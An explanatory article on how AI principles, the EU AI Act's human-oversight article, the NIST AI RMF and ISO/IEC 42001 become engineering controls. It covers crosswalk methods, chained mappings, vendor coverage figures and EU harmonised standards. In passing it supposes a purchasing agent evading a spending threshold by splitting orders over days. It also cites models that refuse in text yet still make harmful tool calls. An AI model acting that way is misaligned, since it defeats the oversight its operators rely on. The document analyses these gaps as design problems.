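# How AI principles and laws are translated into engineering controls

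## What principles, legal articles, standards and controls are

Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many texts about how AI should behave. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracks well over a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding. Few of these texts specify what an engineer should build. Somebody has to turn them into controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that an organisation can put in place and check. This work passes through several kinds of document and author, and the meaning of the original text can change along the way.

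The demand that AI agents must remain under human oversight can be interpreted in different ways. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system, often over many steps. A company that uses an agent to order supplies could have a manager approve every order before it goes out. It could also let the agent order on its own while an employee watches a screen with a stop button, or let orders under €1,000 through and hold larger ones for approval. Or it could have nobody watch the agent, but have an accountant read the log at the end of each month, with the power to return what the agent bought.

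The company could truthfully describe any of these agents as under human oversight, but the versions handle a mistaken €5,000 order differently. In the first and third, a manager reviews the order before it goes out. In the second, it goes out unless the employee stops it quickly. In the fourth, nobody sees it until weeks later. The third version would also let through six orders of €900, totalling €5,400, without anyone reviewing them. The requirement, as worded, does not specify which version is good enough.

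### From a principle to a piece of evidence

A principle is a general statement of what AI should respect, without a method for achieving it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles, contains five principles on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. Under these principles, AI developers and operators should provide safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", suited to the context and the state of the art. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principles had 47 adherents at that point, including the EU (OECD, 2024). They are not legally binding, but adhering governments make a political commitment to do their best to follow them.

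A legal article, by contrast, creates a duty for somebody. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a binding law that sorts AI by intended use: it prohibits some practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, for example in employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Those duties fall mainly on providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

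- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 is far more definite than the OECD's wording, but it still leaves most decisions to engineers, such as how fast the stop must work and how many agents one person may watch. The only quantity in the article concerns remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Official guidance fills some of these gaps, including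 a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. The article covers only high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that orders stationery probably would not. The duty does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law called the AI Omnibus moved the start for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

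A framework is a structured set of goals and activities for managing risk. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023, groups its activities under four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (establish the context and find the risks), Measure (assess and track them) and Manage (decide what to do about them and do it). One outcome under Map is that an organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The organisation decides what those processes should be. The framework is voluntary, although US agencies refer to it and some treat it as an expected baseline.

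ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It has an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives. Adoption is voluntary, and an accredited body can certify an organisation that meets the requirements. Dhiman points out that the AI Act regulates a system and the parties responsible for it, the AI RMF describes a risk-management process, and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation. These differences are easy to miss in a crosswalk, a table that relates elements of one text to elements of another, but they matter because a well-run organisation can still release an agent with a poor stop button.

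The clearest examples of controls are in control catalogues, numbered collections from which organisations select. NIST SP 800-53, the main American catalogue, covers security and privacy for information systems in general and predates AI agents by many years. One entry, AC-3(2), requires dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve certain actions before they go ahead. The entry leaves the list of actions blank for the adopting organisation to fill in, and NIST calls such a blank an organisation-defined parameter. US federal agencies must select controls from the catalogue for their systems, but private companies don't have to use it unless a contract or a regulator requires them to.

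A written control doesn't stop anything until some mechanism carries it out. For an AI agent, this mechanism is often a runtime guardrail, which allows, blocks, delays, changes or escalates an action while the agent runs. ToolSafe, for example, is a research system that examines an agent's steps and intervenes before a harmful tool call goes through. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) includes it in a review of 24 sources. No law names ToolSafe or anything like it, and whoever runs the agent decides whether to install such a guardrail.

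The last layer is assurance evidence, meaning records that show a control exists, ran and had an effect. An ordinary example is a log entry recording which manager approved an order and when. Proof-of-Guardrail, another system in the same review, addresses a harder case, in which a company claims that a guardrail protects its agent and an outsider wants proof that the guardrail ran before the agent acted. The AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems. For other systems, record-keeping depends on sector rules, contracts and company policy.

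Koch and Wellbrock argue that the link between written obligations and running mechanisms is weak. They read the NIST and ISO texts as deliberately leaving open where in the software to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, and which records would allow someone to replay a disputed action.

### How the problem came to notice

In the late 2010s, many companies, ministries and professional bodies published ethics guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 of these documents to see whether they agreed. 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from an individual African or South American country. The study sorted the contents under eleven headings, none of which was human oversight. Transparency appeared in 73 documents,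 justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No heading appeared in all 84.

The documents agreed less than those counts suggest. Those that called for transparency differed over whether an organisation should disclose its source code, its use of data, its systems' limitations or its investments in AI. They also differed over how to achieve transparency, partly depending on who wrote them. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

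The best-known criticism came the same year from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Many of the new guidelines resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that principles had worked tolerably well in medicine because it has things AI development lacks: a common aim and a formal duty to put the patient first, a long professional history with norms of good conduct, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish failure. Without these, people can agree on a word like "fairness" and discover only when they have to build something that they disagree about what it means. He also cited research on professional codes. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions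 of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that codes had an effect only where organisations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

He argues that people make a new value judgement each time they move from a principle to a norm, and from the norm to a requirement. Wide agreement on the principle therefore does nothing to justify the requirement, which needs its own defence. The rest of his case is partly out of date, because the AI Act gives the EU binding rules with penalties, but this point still applies to every later attempt to turn principles into requirements.

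Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help them with ethical questions. They argued that the field had largely settled the "what" of AI ethics and should turn to the "how". They sorted publicly available tools and methods by principle and stage of development so that developers could look up something to use. They found that the tools were unevenly spread and that their usefulness was uncertain.

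Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, find that approaches to oversight still rest on high-level principles that are hard to turn into system behaviour, and that the control they provide is often limited or illusory. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, argues that the AI Act and the AI RMF often lack enforceable controls that cover development from start to finish, and proposes gates at each stage with measurable thresholds that a system must meet. Catapang has published a plan for testing the gates, but no results yet.

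### Values, norms and design requirements

In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy, an engineering ethics tool for turning values into design requirements. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) restates its three levels. Values at the top are general descriptions of what is desirable. Norms in the middle express what respect for a value means in a given setting. Design requirements at the bottom are specific enough to build to. Van de Poel's example, which appears in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of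 the area.

Going down a level means specifying, such as deciding how much space is "enough". Going up means giving the reason, for example that the 450 square centimetres are meant to provide living space, which in turn serves welfare. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, stress that the steps down are not deductions. Nobody can derive 450 from the idea of welfare, and EU lawmakers later raised the figure to 550 in a 1999 directive that also banned such cages from 2012.

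People can disagree about what a principle means before they write any norms. Van de Poel gives three accounts of privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, users need an interface for deciding who sees which data and for changing those decisions later. If privacy means that data flows only where the norms of a setting allow (to a doctor, say, but not to an employer), designers must establish those norms beforehand and build them into the app. Each version of the app would protect privacy under one account, but a critic who held a different account could fault it.

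Aizenberg and van den Hoven, following van de Poel, list four things "for the sake of" can mean: the lower element is a means to the higher one, a goal whose achievement contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. These differences matter for human oversight. Holding an order until a manager approves it is a means of oversight. Keeping a log only enables oversight, because someone still has to read the log.

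The hierarchy provides a test for any translated principle, which is whether someone who sees only the control can tell the reason for it. A rule that holds orders above €1,000 until a manager has seen the supplier, the amount and the agent's reasons passes. A rule that the approval field in the order record must not be empty fails, because the system could comply by having a script fill in the field. The test is limited because stakeholders may agree on a requirement for different reasons, as van de Poel allows, so there may be several reasons to identify. It also does not address what to build in the first place. When someone at his lecture asked whether it would be better not to design battery cages at all, van de Poel conceded that the question mattered morally and that his approach did not cover it.

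### What agents change

Much of this vocabulary suits a system that produces an output, such as a credit score, for a person to act on. Three of the five abilities in Article 14 concern output. An agent, however, acts by itself, and harm can arise from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. For example, an agent may have good reason to open a customer's file and good reason to email a supplier, but if it puts what it found in the file into the email, it leaks personal data. A guardrail that examines one action at a time would allow both actions. Controlling a model's text is not enough either, since Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which models that refused a harmful request in text did not reliably refrain from making the corresponding tool call.

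They conclude that governance should apply to the path an agent takes. One paper in their review treats a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation. For the purchasing agent, such a policy could add each proposed order to the day's earlier purchases and hold the order if the total passed €1,000. The second order of €900 would then wait for a manager. This would reduce the gap in the third version of the agent, though an agent could still avoid the check by spreading its orders over a week. Choosing the period over which to total the orders is another value judgement, because the principles don't specify it.

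*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) argues that the gap appears before anyone writes a guardrail, when organisations hand decisions to agents without specifying which ones. It proposes a written delegation policy that covers, among other things, the agent's purpose, graduated levels of authority, memory and coordination with others. The paper acknowledges that turning this policy into checks that run while the agent works is an open problem.

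## How a crosswalk records the relation between two texts

Few organisations have only one text to follow. The company with the purchasing agent might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, have promised a customer that it follows the AI RMF, and expect the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply to another of its agents, which screens job applicants. To avoid doing the same work three times, it looks for a crosswalk, a table that relates the texts to each other. People in compliance also call this a mapping, and they use both words loosely.

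*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), usually cited as NIST IR 8477, sets out NIST's method for relating other texts to its own publications on cybersecurity and privacy. It begins with the problem that many mappings record only that two elements are related. One of its examples pairs an "Identity Governance" control from another standard with AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53. A reader can't tell from this pairing whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, whether one has to come first, or whether they merely overlap. The mapping saves the reader a little time in finding the right page, but the reader still has to read both controls to work out how they are related.

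The method is for requirements written in ordinary prose. Someone has to interpret a sentence about account management, both when making the mapping and when using it, whereas a machine can compare two software settings without ambiguity.

### From a use case to a reviewed sample

Before comparing anything, the mapper writes down what the mapping is for. NIST suggests recording five assumptions: who will use the mapping, why they would want it, which kinds of concept it compares, which direction it runs in, and how exhaustive it will be. The company could cover most of these in one sentence by writing that the engineers who build its applicant-screening agent need to know which ISO/IEC 42001 controls help most in meeting Article 14. A lawyer who wants to know whether the certificate is enough would need a different mapping.

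Choosing the kinds of concept to map takes the most thought, because most texts have several levels. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and some controls have enhancements, such as AC-3(2) on dual authorisation. A mapping that stopped at the family "Access Control" would be quick to make but nearly useless to an engineer. Mapping everything at the lowest level could take too long, since a document with ten high-level concepts may have a thousand low-level ones.

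Two texts can also cover different subjects, such as staff skills and system safeguards. Scarfone and colleagues want the mapper to state how the texts relate as wholes before pairing their parts. Dhiman's contrast between a law about systems and a standard about organisations is one example. Without such a statement, a reader may mistake a company procedure for a property of the agent.

NIST recommends recording the strongest direct relationships and advises against exhaustive mappings in most cases, because indirect and tenuous links would bury the useful ones. This is sensible, but it means a pair may be missing only because the mapper left out weak links.

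Next the mapper chooses a relationship style, a fixed vocabulary for describing how two elements relate. The mapper then begins the comparison with a representative sample, using a spreadsheet or something equally simple. Other experts review the sample together with the use case. They may find that the labels are inconsistent or that the style doesn't suit the texts, and there is less to redo if they find this after thirty pairs than after a thousand. The mapper also writes down the reason for each label and, even for a one-way mapping, may check the pairs in the other direction, which sometimes reveals a relationship nobody had noticed.

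The review is meant to limit individual bias, but NIST doesn't ask reviewers to label the pairs independently or report how often they agree. A finished mapping can therefore look uniform even if the experts disagreed about half of the pairs.

### The four styles

A *concept crosswalk*, in NIST's strict sense, records only that a relationship exists. It suits mappers who want to point readers to further information, have few resources, or need a first draft. Its use case is the only clue to what the pairs mean.

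A *structural* mapping records which element belongs under which, usually within one text. For example, the category DE.AE in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) contains the subcategory DE.AE-07. Anyone can see this in the document, so NIST regards the style as fully objective. A structural mapping doesn't show whether an organisation needs the child element to achieve the parent.

A *supportive* mapping records how one element helps to achieve another. A supports B when an organisation can apply A, alone or with other things, to achieve B in whole or in part. The mapper can add one of three properties. Suppose B is the requirement that a person can safely halt an agent:

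- **Example of:** A is one way of achieving B, and there are others. A stop button on a supervisor's screen fits here, since a command that withdraws the agent's passwords might also do the job.
- **Integral to:** A is a component of B, and nobody can achieve B without it. Some channel that carries the halt command to the running agent is integral.
- **Precedes:** A has to be in place before B but is not part of it. The company might have to decide who may halt the agent before it can give anyone the button.

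None of these properties means that A is enough. The company could build the channel and still have no safe halt, because the agent might stop halfway through a payment. The supportive style also has labels for identical wording, equivalent meaning and "contrary" elements, which contradict each other at some point. The "contrary" label is useful when, for example, a privacy rule requires an agent's logs to be deleted after 30 days and an audit rule requires them to be kept for a year. A crosswalk that records only that the rules are related would list them side by side as if they agreed.

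A *set theory* mapping treats two elements, A and B, as collections of content and compares them. A may be a subset of B, a superset of B or equal to B. The two may also intersect, meaning that they overlap but each has content the other lacks, or they may have no relationship. Every label comes with a rationale, which is *syntactic* if it is based on the elements' wording, *semantic* if it is based on their meaning, and *functional* if it is based on the results of carrying them out.

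### One pair, several correct labels

NIST illustrates the rationales with PR.AC-1, from version 1.1 of the CSF, and PR.AC-P1, from its Privacy Framework. Both require an organisation to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials, PR.AC-1 for authorised "devices, users and processes" and PR.AC-P1 for authorised "individuals, processes, and devices". The two intersect when compared word for word, because each has a word the other lacks. When compared by meaning, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" are the same people, but PR.AC-1 is a subset if users are only some of the individuals. NIST's published mapping lists the pair as semantic and equal, which reflects a judgement that the two words mean the same thing.

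The same mapping uses other rationales in neighbouring rows. It compares the two frameworks' broad "Protect" functions by their wording, and their rules on physical access by what the rules do. A count of the "equal" rows in such a table would therefore combine rows judged equal on different grounds.

In a second, more troubling example, NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, the documentation of a machine-readable format, compares a control that requires TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, with one that requires TLS version 1.2 or later. NIST labels the first control a subset of the second when comparing their wording, because the second includes everything in the first and adds a minimum version. But it labels the first a superset of the second when comparing their function, because four versions of TLS would satisfy the first and only two would satisfy the second.

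Both labels are defensible, because a stricter rule makes more demands and permits fewer systems. But Scarfone and colleagues define a superset as an element that contains everything the other does and more. In their physical access example, the functional superset requires an organisation to manage and protect access to its assets, while the other framework requires it only to manage access to data and devices. A reader who applied that definition to the TLS pair would wrongly conclude that a server running TLS 1.0 satisfies the stricter control. Before acting on a "superset" label, readers need to know whether the mapper was counting demands or permitted systems.

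The same confusion could affect rules on human oversight. The rule "A manager reviews every order" lets the manager approve orders in advance or read the log at the end of the month, while "A manager reviews every order before it goes out" allows only advance approval. The looser rule is the superset when the rules are compared by the systems they permit, and a company that met it with monthly reviews would still fail the stricter one.

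### Why overlap does not convert into support

If a company wants to turn an old set theory mapping into a supportive one, software can convert most of the labels. "Subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)", "equal" becomes "equivalent", and "superset of" becomes "is supported by (integral to)". NIST gives no conversion for "intersects with", because that label records that two elements overlap but not what they share.

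Suppose one control requires a manager to approve orders above €1,000 and the agent to log each approval. Another text requires that a person can halt the agent and that the company logs each halt. The two requirements intersect because both involve logging what a person did. But the approval control doesn't help anyone halt the agent, so software that converted "intersects with" into "supports" would be wrong here. In another pair, the overlap might be the part that matters, and an expert has to reread both texts to find out. Otherwise, the mapper can delete the labels, which turns any mapping into a crosswalk that records only that the two are related.

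NIST recommends the set theory style for texts that mostly match, such as two versions of one standard, where few pairs of provisions overlap only partly. The style is poorly suited to mapping a law about systems to a standard about organisations.

### Reading the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST hosts. It has two columns, with the AI RMF's 72 outcomes on the left and clauses of the standard on the right. It has no column for the type of relationship or the rationale, and no stated use case. NIST states on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other text or that either text comprehensively covers the other.

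Under Govern 1.3, an organisation should have processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance. The table lists clauses 6.1.1 (General), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment) beside it. A reader can infer that whoever made the table saw a connection, and that risk assessment records are a good place to look for material that is useful for both texts.

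The row doesn't show whether meeting all three clauses is enough to achieve Govern 1.3, whether meeting one would be enough, or whether any of them is necessary. An organisation might assess and treat the risks of all its systems in the same depth and never decide which ones deserve more attention. To find out whether the clauses allow this, a reader has to check the clauses themselves. If the mapper had written "6.1.2 supports Govern 1.3 (integral to)", an organisation without a risk assessment would at least know that it had to do one, whereas "example of" would let it look for another way to achieve Govern 1.3.

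Manage 2.4 is the outcome closest to a stop button. To meet it, an organization needs mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or results don't fit their intended use. The crosswalk pairs it with four entries, on the intended use of the system, information for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design. Two of the four are about documents. A company could document an agent thoroughly even if nobody could switch it off, and the crosswalk doesn't note this gap.

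Many entries in the right-hand column, including these four, have numbers that begin with B. They refer to Annex B of the standard, which gives guidance on implementing the controls listed under matching numbers in Annex A. So the crosswalk often pairs an outcome with guidance rather than a control, and it states no use case that would explain this choice of concept type.

The table also contains errors. Map 1.4, on the business value of a system, points to "B.2.2 Customers", but elsewhere in the table B.2.2 is the AI policy and "Customers" is B.10.4. Either clause would make some sense there, and without a written reason for the pairing, a reader can't tell whether the number or the title is wrong. Govern 3.2, on roles in the oversight of AI systems, points to "B.3.2 Management review inputs". B.3.2 is about roles and responsibilities, so the number is probably right. Govern 5.2 appears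 twice, with a different list of clauses each time.

NIST also hosts a more careful crosswalk, supplied by the American standards committee INCITS/AI, between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management. The committee defined its notation and identified a clause, on communication and consultation, that has no counterpart in the AI RMF. But its table is much less detailed, because it maps only the AI RMF's four functions and none of the outcomes under them.

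Both texts in the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk can change after the mapping is made. The mapper worked from the final draft of the standard, one step before publication. The framework on the left-hand side, from NIST (2023), now carries a notice online that it is being revised. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3.1, which calls for diverse teams, may therefore lose the wording that the ISO clauses mapped to it were supposed to match.

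### What happens when mappings are chained

Comparing every pair of texts takes a lot of work, so people link mappings together. The OSCAL Foundation (2025), which promotes NIST's machine-readable format, describes a company that builds its own set of controls and maps it to other requirements "to demonstrate coverage". If that company has mapped its controls to ISO/IEC 42001 and finds a published mapping from ISO/IEC 42001 to the AI Act, it can follow the links from its controls to the Act.

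NIST runs an online catalogue with a tool that links two security or privacy texts through a third text that both are mapped to. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) calls the results derived relationship mappings. For example, requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, a security standard for contractors, relates to the control CM-8 in SP 800-53. Four subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework also relate to CM-8, so the tool can list them as candidates for comparison with 3.4.1.

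The agency calls such results non-authoritative and intends them as a starting point for a person's own analysis. It warns that implementing one element does not imply compliance with the other, even where the derived relation is "equal". The two elements may also be at very different levels of detail. For example, a chain can pair a CSF subcategory that covers managing identities for users, services and hardware with the control IA-7, which covers only authentication to a cryptographic module.

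Set theory shows which links still hold. The table below assumes that both links use the same rationale and that the sets contain demands, so a superset contains more demands.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has that same relation to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Superset | A is a superset of C |
| Superset | Subset | A and C share at least B |
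| Intersects | Subset | A and C overlap |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |
| Related (crosswalk) | Related (crosswalk) | Nothing |

To show that doing A also satisfies C, a company needs "equal" or "superset" at every link. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but that only shows that A is part of what C requires. If A and C are both parts of B, they may be different parts, as approval and logging are both parts of oversight. NIST is rightly more cautious than the table about "equal". Its experts use the label for elements that are the same "although not necessarily identical", and small differences can add up along a chain.

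Supportive labels can't be safely chained either. Scarfone and colleagues caution readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. If A helps with one part of B, and a different part of B helps with C, A may do nothing for C.

If a control meets part of a framework, and the framework overlaps with part of a legal article, those two facts don't determine how much of the article the control meets. Suppose the article and the framework each have ten elements and share five, and the control meets five of the framework's elements. Depending on how many of those five are shared, the control meets between zero and five of the article's elements through the framework.

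Suppose the framework has *n* elements, the article shares *s* of them, and the control meets *k* of them. The control then meets at least *s + k − n* of the shared elements (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *s* and *k*. For example, if the framework has ten elements and the article shares five, a control that meets eight of the ten misses only two, so it meets at least three of the shared five. A control that meets only five of the ten might meet none of the shared elements.

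Multiplying the two halves does not establish that the control meets a quarter of the article. That figure, two and a half elements, is the average over all 252 ways of picking five elements from ten, but organisations don't pick controls at random. They may well choose the elements that are cheapest to meet, and these could be mostly shared or mostly not. The control may also meet elements of the article that the framework leaves out, which only a direct comparison would reveal.

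### What a coverage percentage counts

Vendors often summarize a mapping with a coverage percentage, the share of one text's elements that the mapping links to another text. TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance software, publishes figures that illustrate how these percentages work but are not evidence of how far the texts agree.

The header of TheArtOfService's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs EU AI Act* advertises "100% coverage" and no gaps. Further down the page, the vendor reports that work done for ISO/IEC 42001 provides evidence for 17 of 43 AI Act requirements, or 39.5%. On its *AI governance* page, the vendor repeats this figure and adds that meeting the standard doesn't satisfy much of the law and that any tool claiming otherwise "has not read both".

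| | "100%" | 39.5% |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor counts | ISO controls with at least one candidate link to the Act | AI Act requirements that ISO work evidences |
| Total | 38 ISO controls | 43 AI Act requirements |
| Result | 38 of 38 | 17 of 43 |
| Review of the links | None | A language model argued against each link |

The vendor explains on the page that the two figures measure different things. The 100% is a share of the standard, so it can't show how much of the law remains to be done. In the publicly visible part of the table, four ISO controls (on the AI policy, its review, its alignment with other policies, and roles) all link to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. Those links help four controls count towards the 38, but they lead to only one of the 43 requirements. Because several controls can link to the same requirement, every control in the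 standard could have a link even if most of the law had none.

The figure changes again in the other direction, where work done for the AI Act provides evidence for 22 of the 38 ISO controls, or 57.9%. Two other counts on the page exceed the standard's total of 38 controls. The "112 controls mapped" in the header must be the number of links, but the vendor also states in an FAQ answer that 45 ISO controls have no equivalent in the Act.

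The vendor chose to reduce the AI Act's 113 articles to 43 requirements, each of which counts the same. Article 14, on human oversight, is one of the 26 requirements that the vendor lists as gaps. A company that met every requirement except human oversight would score 42 out of 43, or 98%.

How much two texts appear to overlap depends on the level of detail of the comparison as well as its direction. INCITS/AI also supplied the *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which relates the AI RMF's 19 categories to a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems and has a dash wherever nothing corresponds. Eleven of the categories, or 58%, have an entry. Counting by function instead would give 75%, because Govern, Map and Measure each have at least one entry and only Manage has none.

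Two counts of the same outcomes can differ widely, because it is much easier to link two requirements than to show that work done for one satisfies the other. In the crosswalk that contains Govern 1.3, all 72 outcomes of the AI RMF have at least one clause of ISO/IEC 42001 beside them, so a count of links would give 100%. By TheArtOfService's stricter test, the standard provides evidence for 34 of the same 72, or 47%.

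The vendor's figures also show that multiplying the percentages from two crosswalks doesn't reliably give the percentage for a third. The AI RMF provides evidence for 30 of the 38 ISO controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 provides evidence for 17 of the 43 AI Act requirements. Multiplying the two shares suggests that the AI RMF provides evidence for about 13 of the 43 requirements. But the number could be anywhere from 0 to 17, depending on how many of the 17 requirements rely on the eight ISO controls that the AI RMF leaves out. The vendor's direct comparison gives 11.

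### Mappings that software can read

A few more fields could hold much of what a two-column table leaves out. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides them in a machine-readable format. According to NIST's outline of the format, a mapping file must state its method, rationale, status and purpose, and may include a confidence score and a coverage figure. Each entry must carry a relationship label, and the mapper can override the general rationale for a single pair, as in the TLS example.

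NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index* advises mappers to compare individual statements within controls where possible, because a vague "intersects with" between two long controls may be replaced by several precise relations between their sentences. A mapping file can also list controls left unmapped, but NIST tells readers not to infer anything from what is missing, because no one can know how complete a mapping is.

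NIST expects accurate mappings to save assessors time by letting them reuse results and evidence from one text for another, but it warns against doing this for derived mappings in its catalogue. Reuse is reasonable for a direct, well-reviewed pair in which the source demands at least as much as the target, and unsafe when the two only overlap. The format records the mapper's judgement so that someone can check it, but it can't ensure that the judgement is sound. For example, the coverage field counts an "equal" or "equivalent" pair in full and a partial match as "an appropriate fraction", but the only method NIST defines for setting the number is called "arbitrary", a qualitative estimate with no strict formula.

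Gemara, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes a similar approach with different labels. Its guide to mapping documents lists eight, including "implements", "supports", "equivalent", the less specific "relates-to", and "no-match". For each target, the mapper can add a reason, a level of confidence and the contexts in which the relation holds. Recording contexts would suit AI agents, since a control that works for an agent with one tool may not work for the same agent with twenty.

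A mapper can also rate the strength of a link from 1 to 10. OpenSSF's *MappingDocument*, which is still marked experimental, defines strength as the author's estimate of how completely the source satisfies the target. The guide's example links a rule on protecting code branches to "broken access control", a category in a well-known list of web security risks. The link is labelled "relates-to" with a strength of 6, and the stated reason is that branch protection reduces unauthorised changes to code. A reader can dispute that reason but cannot check why the strength is 6 rather than 3.

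## From legal articles to standards and codes of practice

EU law gives weight to one kind of mapping, the annex to a harmonised standard that shows which legal requirements the standard's clauses cover. A mapping on a vendor's website has no legal force. Harmonised standards are European standards that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do can gain an advantage if an authority questions their product.

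### The route in order

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements", which state the results a product must achieve, and have left the technical detail to standards bodies. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for high-risk AI systems. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other articles, such as Article 17 on quality management, place duties on the provider as an organisation.

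The European Commission then sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the requirements to cover. It made its first AI request in 2023, so the drafters started before lawmakers had agreed on the text of the Act. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The national bodies collect comments on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, then normally hold a formal vote. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but do not draft.

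Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

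Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applicants, and an authority doubts that anyone can properly oversee it. The company has to justify its method of oversight if it invented its own, but if it followed a cited standard on human oversight, the authority has to show that the agent still breaks the law. This presumption of compliance applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so an error in the annex that maps the standard to the law could matter far more than an error in an ordinary crosswalk.

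Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, assess their own systems, so the presumption mainly helps them when an authority inspects the system later. It can matter earlier for manufacturers who build AI into products already covered by other EU safety laws. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute rules, called common specifications, for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The manufacturer could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment because a single standard is missing.

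*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), an interview study of 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". That may be true, but companies had to wait until October 2026 for the first of these standards to be cited.

### Which standards exist in late 2026

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
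| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft dated May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Entered enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Entered enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
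| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |

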